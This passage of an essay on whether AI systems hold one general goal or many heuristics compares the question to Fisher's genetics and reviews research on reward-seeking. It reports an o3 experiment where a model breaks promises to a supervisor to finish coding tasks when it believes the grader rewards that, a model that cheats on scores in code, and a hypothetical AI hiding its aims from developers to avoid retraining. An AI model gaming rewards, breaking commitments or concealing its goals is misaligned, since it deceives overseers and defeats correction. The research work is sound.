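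The most important objection to the behavioral selection model is that it leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks about its own values might change them in ways its training scores would not predict. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen accepts this and says reflection "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". Another reader objected that companies also shape an AI's character by training it on documents about itself, which has little to do with reward. The response was that this can also count as selection, though perhaps of a complicated kind.

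That response makes an already very flexible model harder to refute. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation can describe any behaviour, because one can always credit the AI with a separate desire to do exactly what it did in each situation. They see this as an advantage, since it puts goals and habits into one framework. But the same kind of flexibility made Yule's 1906 theory hard to test.

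The model becomes testable when it specifies what different motivations would lead an AI to do. For example, developers could make a credible offer of high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. An AI that wants reward should accept, even if it knows its developers will then retrain it, whereas one that wants to keep its influence after training should refuse, so as not to give itself away.

This model is mainly about where goals and heuristics come from. It does not claim that a goal is a sum of heuristics, so it could be right even if the aggregation proposal is wrong.

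### Do the four conditions hold?

Fisher had measurements that both sides accepted, but AI researchers have no measure of goals that is as widely accepted. Khan and colleagues objected to the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues used as evidence of consistent preferences. Hägele and colleagues measured how erratic a model's errors are and called this "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this technical meaning is uninteresting and that they slip between it and the ordinary one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Pearson thought of scientific laws in much the same way, as summaries of experience. Fisher did not have to change Pearson's philosophy, but he did need measurements that Pearson would accept.

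Nobody has established the heuristics independently either. Fisher explained height using factors that Mendelians had already inferred from crosses. A researcher who infers heuristics from an AI's behaviour and then uses them to explain the same behaviour has done very little to test the explanation.

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* suggests how to test such claims more strictly. It considers an agent with one tendency to approach cheese and another to move towards the upper right corner. The agent's distance from the cheese might determine how strongly each tendency counts. This explanation would fail if no consistent rule connected the situation to the strengths of the tendencies, or if the rule was no simpler than a list of every situation and the agent's move in it. The second condition prevents researchers from inventing a new heuristic for each observation.

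The toy example derives the behaviour of a whole system from its parts, which was Fisher's third advantage, but its assumptions are far less secure. The halves and quarters in his formulas came from Mendelian segregation. Nothing comparable fixes the probability of 0.6, the number of active heuristics or the rule that the majority decides, so a researcher could adjust them to match almost any degree of consistency.

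The fourth condition was a rule connecting what the two sides had studied separately, as Fisher connected dominance to the resemblance between siblings. *Physics of RL* (2026) offers a candidate. In its mathematical model, an AI can approach each training task either by reasoning about reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Success makes the AI more likely to use the same approach again, and some of the learning carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about reward gives better results on average, and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, it takes over once the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be.

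This rule links the variety of training, which developers can control, to whether an AI learns local heuristics or one general motivation. But the model unrealistically assumes that each attempt at a task is either wholly reward-seeking or not at all, and that getting better at one approach never helps the other. The essay proposes experiments on language models to measure the quantities involved, and until they are run it is too early to say that this condition holds.

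### What could serve as a cross?

AI researchers can intervene much more directly than Mendel could, by retraining a model, changing its internal activity or merging it with another.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of one model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one experiment, one copy's documents described a grader (the automated process that scores a model in training) that rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. Since the copies started out identical, a large difference in their choices is good evidence that beliefs about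 the grader affect what the model does.

The models came from early and late in a training run for OpenAI's o3, without the usual safety training:

| Belief about what the grader rewards | Early model breaks promise | Late model breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, as one would expect if training had given it something like a goal. The result may not hold outside coding. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

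This intervention changes what a model believes, whereas a cross combines inherited differences. Changing internal features is closer to a cross, and can test whether the features' effects add up. *PERSONA* (2026) describes adding activity patterns associated with personality traits to a model's internal activity. The inventiveness pattern alone gave an inventiveness score of 88.4, and the nervousness pattern alone gave a nervousness score of 45.6. Adding both patterns gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8. The two traits hardly interfered with each other, as a simple sum requires. But these scores measure style rather than motivation, and two heuristics that lead to opposite actions might interact much more strongly.

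Saad Saoud (2026), in *Machine Zygote*, reports a literal cross between simulated agents. Each agent's inheritance was a list of 102 numbers, most of which came from either parent with equal probability. Saad Saoud crossed four founders in every combination and measured the behaviour of the 640 offspring before they could learn anything. Both parents affected five of the six traits, including speed. In 60 further tests, replacing one parent while keeping all the random elements of the cross the same changed the offspring's behaviour. The effects of the two parents also interacted too strongly for a simple additive model.

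Saad Saoud built the units of inheritance into these agents, so the crosses could not show whether such units exist. Language models do not come with a list of heuristics. The most useful result to imitate with them may be Mendel's second generation, in which the wrinkled form reappeared unchanged after a generation of round seeds. If training hid a habit in a language model and further training on something else brought it back unchanged, researchers would have better reason to treat that habit as a distinct unit.

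### What measurement could separate the accounts?

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a standard method, reward devaluation, in which a rewarding outcome stops being rewarding. For example, experimenters might move the water in a maze where a rat has learned to find it. If the rat stops going to the old place, it was probably pursuing the water, but if it keeps going there, it has more likely formed a habit.

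The experiment on o3 resembles this, since the late model largely stopped breaking promises when it believed that breaking them would not earn reward. This is evidence against a fixed habit of breaking promises, but it doesn't show that the model has the same goal in every context, because a heuristic such as "in coding tasks, do what the grader rewards" would produce the same result. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some contexts and not in others.

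Fisher separated the effects of dominance from those of the environment by comparing two kinds of relatives that share different things. A comparable test for AI would be to retrain a system in one situation, then look for changes in its behavior in two others, one that shares the original situation's cues, such as the website and the wording of the request, and one that shares its purpose.

Suppose developers retrain the travel-booking agent to choose cheap flights for staff instead of fast ones. They could then ask it to send urgent parcels through the same airline website, and to arrange train tickets for staff by email:

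| What the retraining changed | Parcels, same website | Staff trains, by email |
|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to the website | Cheaper choices | Little change |
| The goal for staff travel | Little change | Cheaper choices |
| The agent's general character | Cheaper choices | Cheaper choices |

With many tasks of each kind, researchers could estimate how much of the change follows the cues and how much follows the purpose. They would have to decide in advance which tasks share cues and which share a purpose, because otherwise they could sort the results to suit either account. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* observes that most current methods for studying AI characters describe behaviour and do not look for evidence that would decide between rival motives.

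The test has a weakness similar to Fisher's neglect of shared homes. The agent might infer from its retraining that the company is short of money and economise on everything, with no change in its habits, goals or character. Højmark and colleagues had this problem in their early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style of code and adopted it, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. They dealt with this by telling each model that the two authorities wanted opposite things. The travel agent's developers could similarly tell the agent that the company has plenty of money and wants its parcels to arrive quickly.

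Researchers could also look for evidence by disabling parts of a system. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest measuring a pattern's influence by how much the AI's actions change without it. In the toy example, disabling ten of the 100 heuristics would lower the chance of choosing A only from 98 to 97 per cent. If one internal representation of a goal controlled the choice, disabling it should have a large effect in many situations. But a network could store a single goal in many overlapping copies, in which case disabling a few of them would also make little difference.

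### Heuristics that learn together

The toy example assumes that heuristics are independent, which is probably false because the same training shapes all of them, often with the same reward. In *Physics of RL*, what an AI learns on one task affects its approach to others, and this transfer allows a general motivation to win.

Even slight dependence among the heuristics can make behaviour much less consistent. If every pair of votes among the 100 heuristics has a correlation of 0.1, their average varies as much as that of about nine independent votes. Nine independent heuristics would choose A only 73 per cent of the time. Adding more heuristics would hardly help, because with that correlation the average always varies more than that of ten independent votes. The exact percentage depends on how the correlation arises, but a large number of heuristics does not guarantee consistent behaviour.

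Fisher's factors were not perfectly independent either, since assortative mating correlated them. He could allow for this because Pearson and Lee had measured how closely husbands and wives resembled each other. To make a similar allowance for heuristics, researchers would first have to identify them and then measure how often they agree.

### Planning and new means

A more serious objection is that a system with a goal can discover ways of reaching it that no heuristic would produce. If all flights were full, a travel agent that represented the purpose of the trip could ask a colleague driving to the same meeting for a lift. An agent with only habits for comparing fares and filling in forms would not think of this, however many such habits it combined. Mallen makes a similar point about AIs that cheat to raise their scores. A capable AI that wants reward will look for creative ways to get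 it, while a kludge is unlikely to invent an unprecedented strategy.

Heredity has no equivalent of an AI system finding new means to the same end. A person's inherited factors add up to a height, but if future systems often find new means to the same end, a simple sum of habits cannot explain their behaviour.

A weaker version of the proposal would survive, in which aggregation explains the content of a system's goals but not its skill in pursuing them. *Value Formation* describes an agent that starts with heuristics and later acquires a general planner. Given a description of the world and a desired state, the planner works out which actions would bring that state about. At first, the heuristics determine which problems the planner is given. In such a system, a sum of heuristics could determine the goals, while the planner determines how to achieve them.

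### Does training unify a system?

*Value Formation* argues that this division would not last. The planner would study the heuristics, work out what they seem to be for and combine them into fewer, broader goals. The essay compares this to someone who grows up loving expensive cars and silk pillows, then decides the real attraction was status. That person no longer values the cars and pillows in their own right and would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne.

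*Value systematization* describes a similar process, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler one. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, who ultimately values only welfare, and start lying whenever it seems useful. The essay argues that discussions of shards have tended to overlook the possibility that a few shards could come to dominate and leave the others with almost no influence.

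One reader asked why an agent with several values would choose to replace them with something simpler. The reply was that separate values often conflict or give no clear answer, and a broader value can settle such cases. This is a plausible account of people who study moral philosophy, but weak evidence about AI training. The essay calls the idea speculative and acknowledges that AIs may unify their values much less than humans do. It also describes the opposite process, in which an AI that cared about resources in general comes to care only about money because money was the only resource in its later training.

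The growing gap in the o3 experiment is some evidence of unification, since beliefs about reward mattered more later in training. Two stages of one training run cannot show how general the trend is, but Højmark and colleagues found a similar rise on average across 14 sets of coding tasks.

If heuristics do merge into a broader goal and lose their separate effects, they differ from Mendel's factors in the most important respect, because this would be closer to blending than to segregation. The aggregation proposal might then describe a system early in training but not later.

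### Different systems, different answers

The two accounts may each be right about different systems. A single genetic factor separated Mendel's tall and short peas, while thousands affect human height. Likewise, a small model trained on a few tasks might depend on a handful of habits, and a larger one with more varied training might have a general goal.

A single model's motivations may also vary with the kind of task. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an experimental model from Anthropic that was interested in cheating on its score when writing code but behaved well in conversation. For the same reason, Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

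In that case, asking whether AI systems in general have one goal or many heuristics would be like asking whether traits in general have one factor or many. Researchers could instead estimate how much of a particular system's behaviour on a set of tasks follows the outcome and how much follows familiar cues. These estimates, like Fisher's shares of variance, would describe the conditions in which they were made. They could change with further training.
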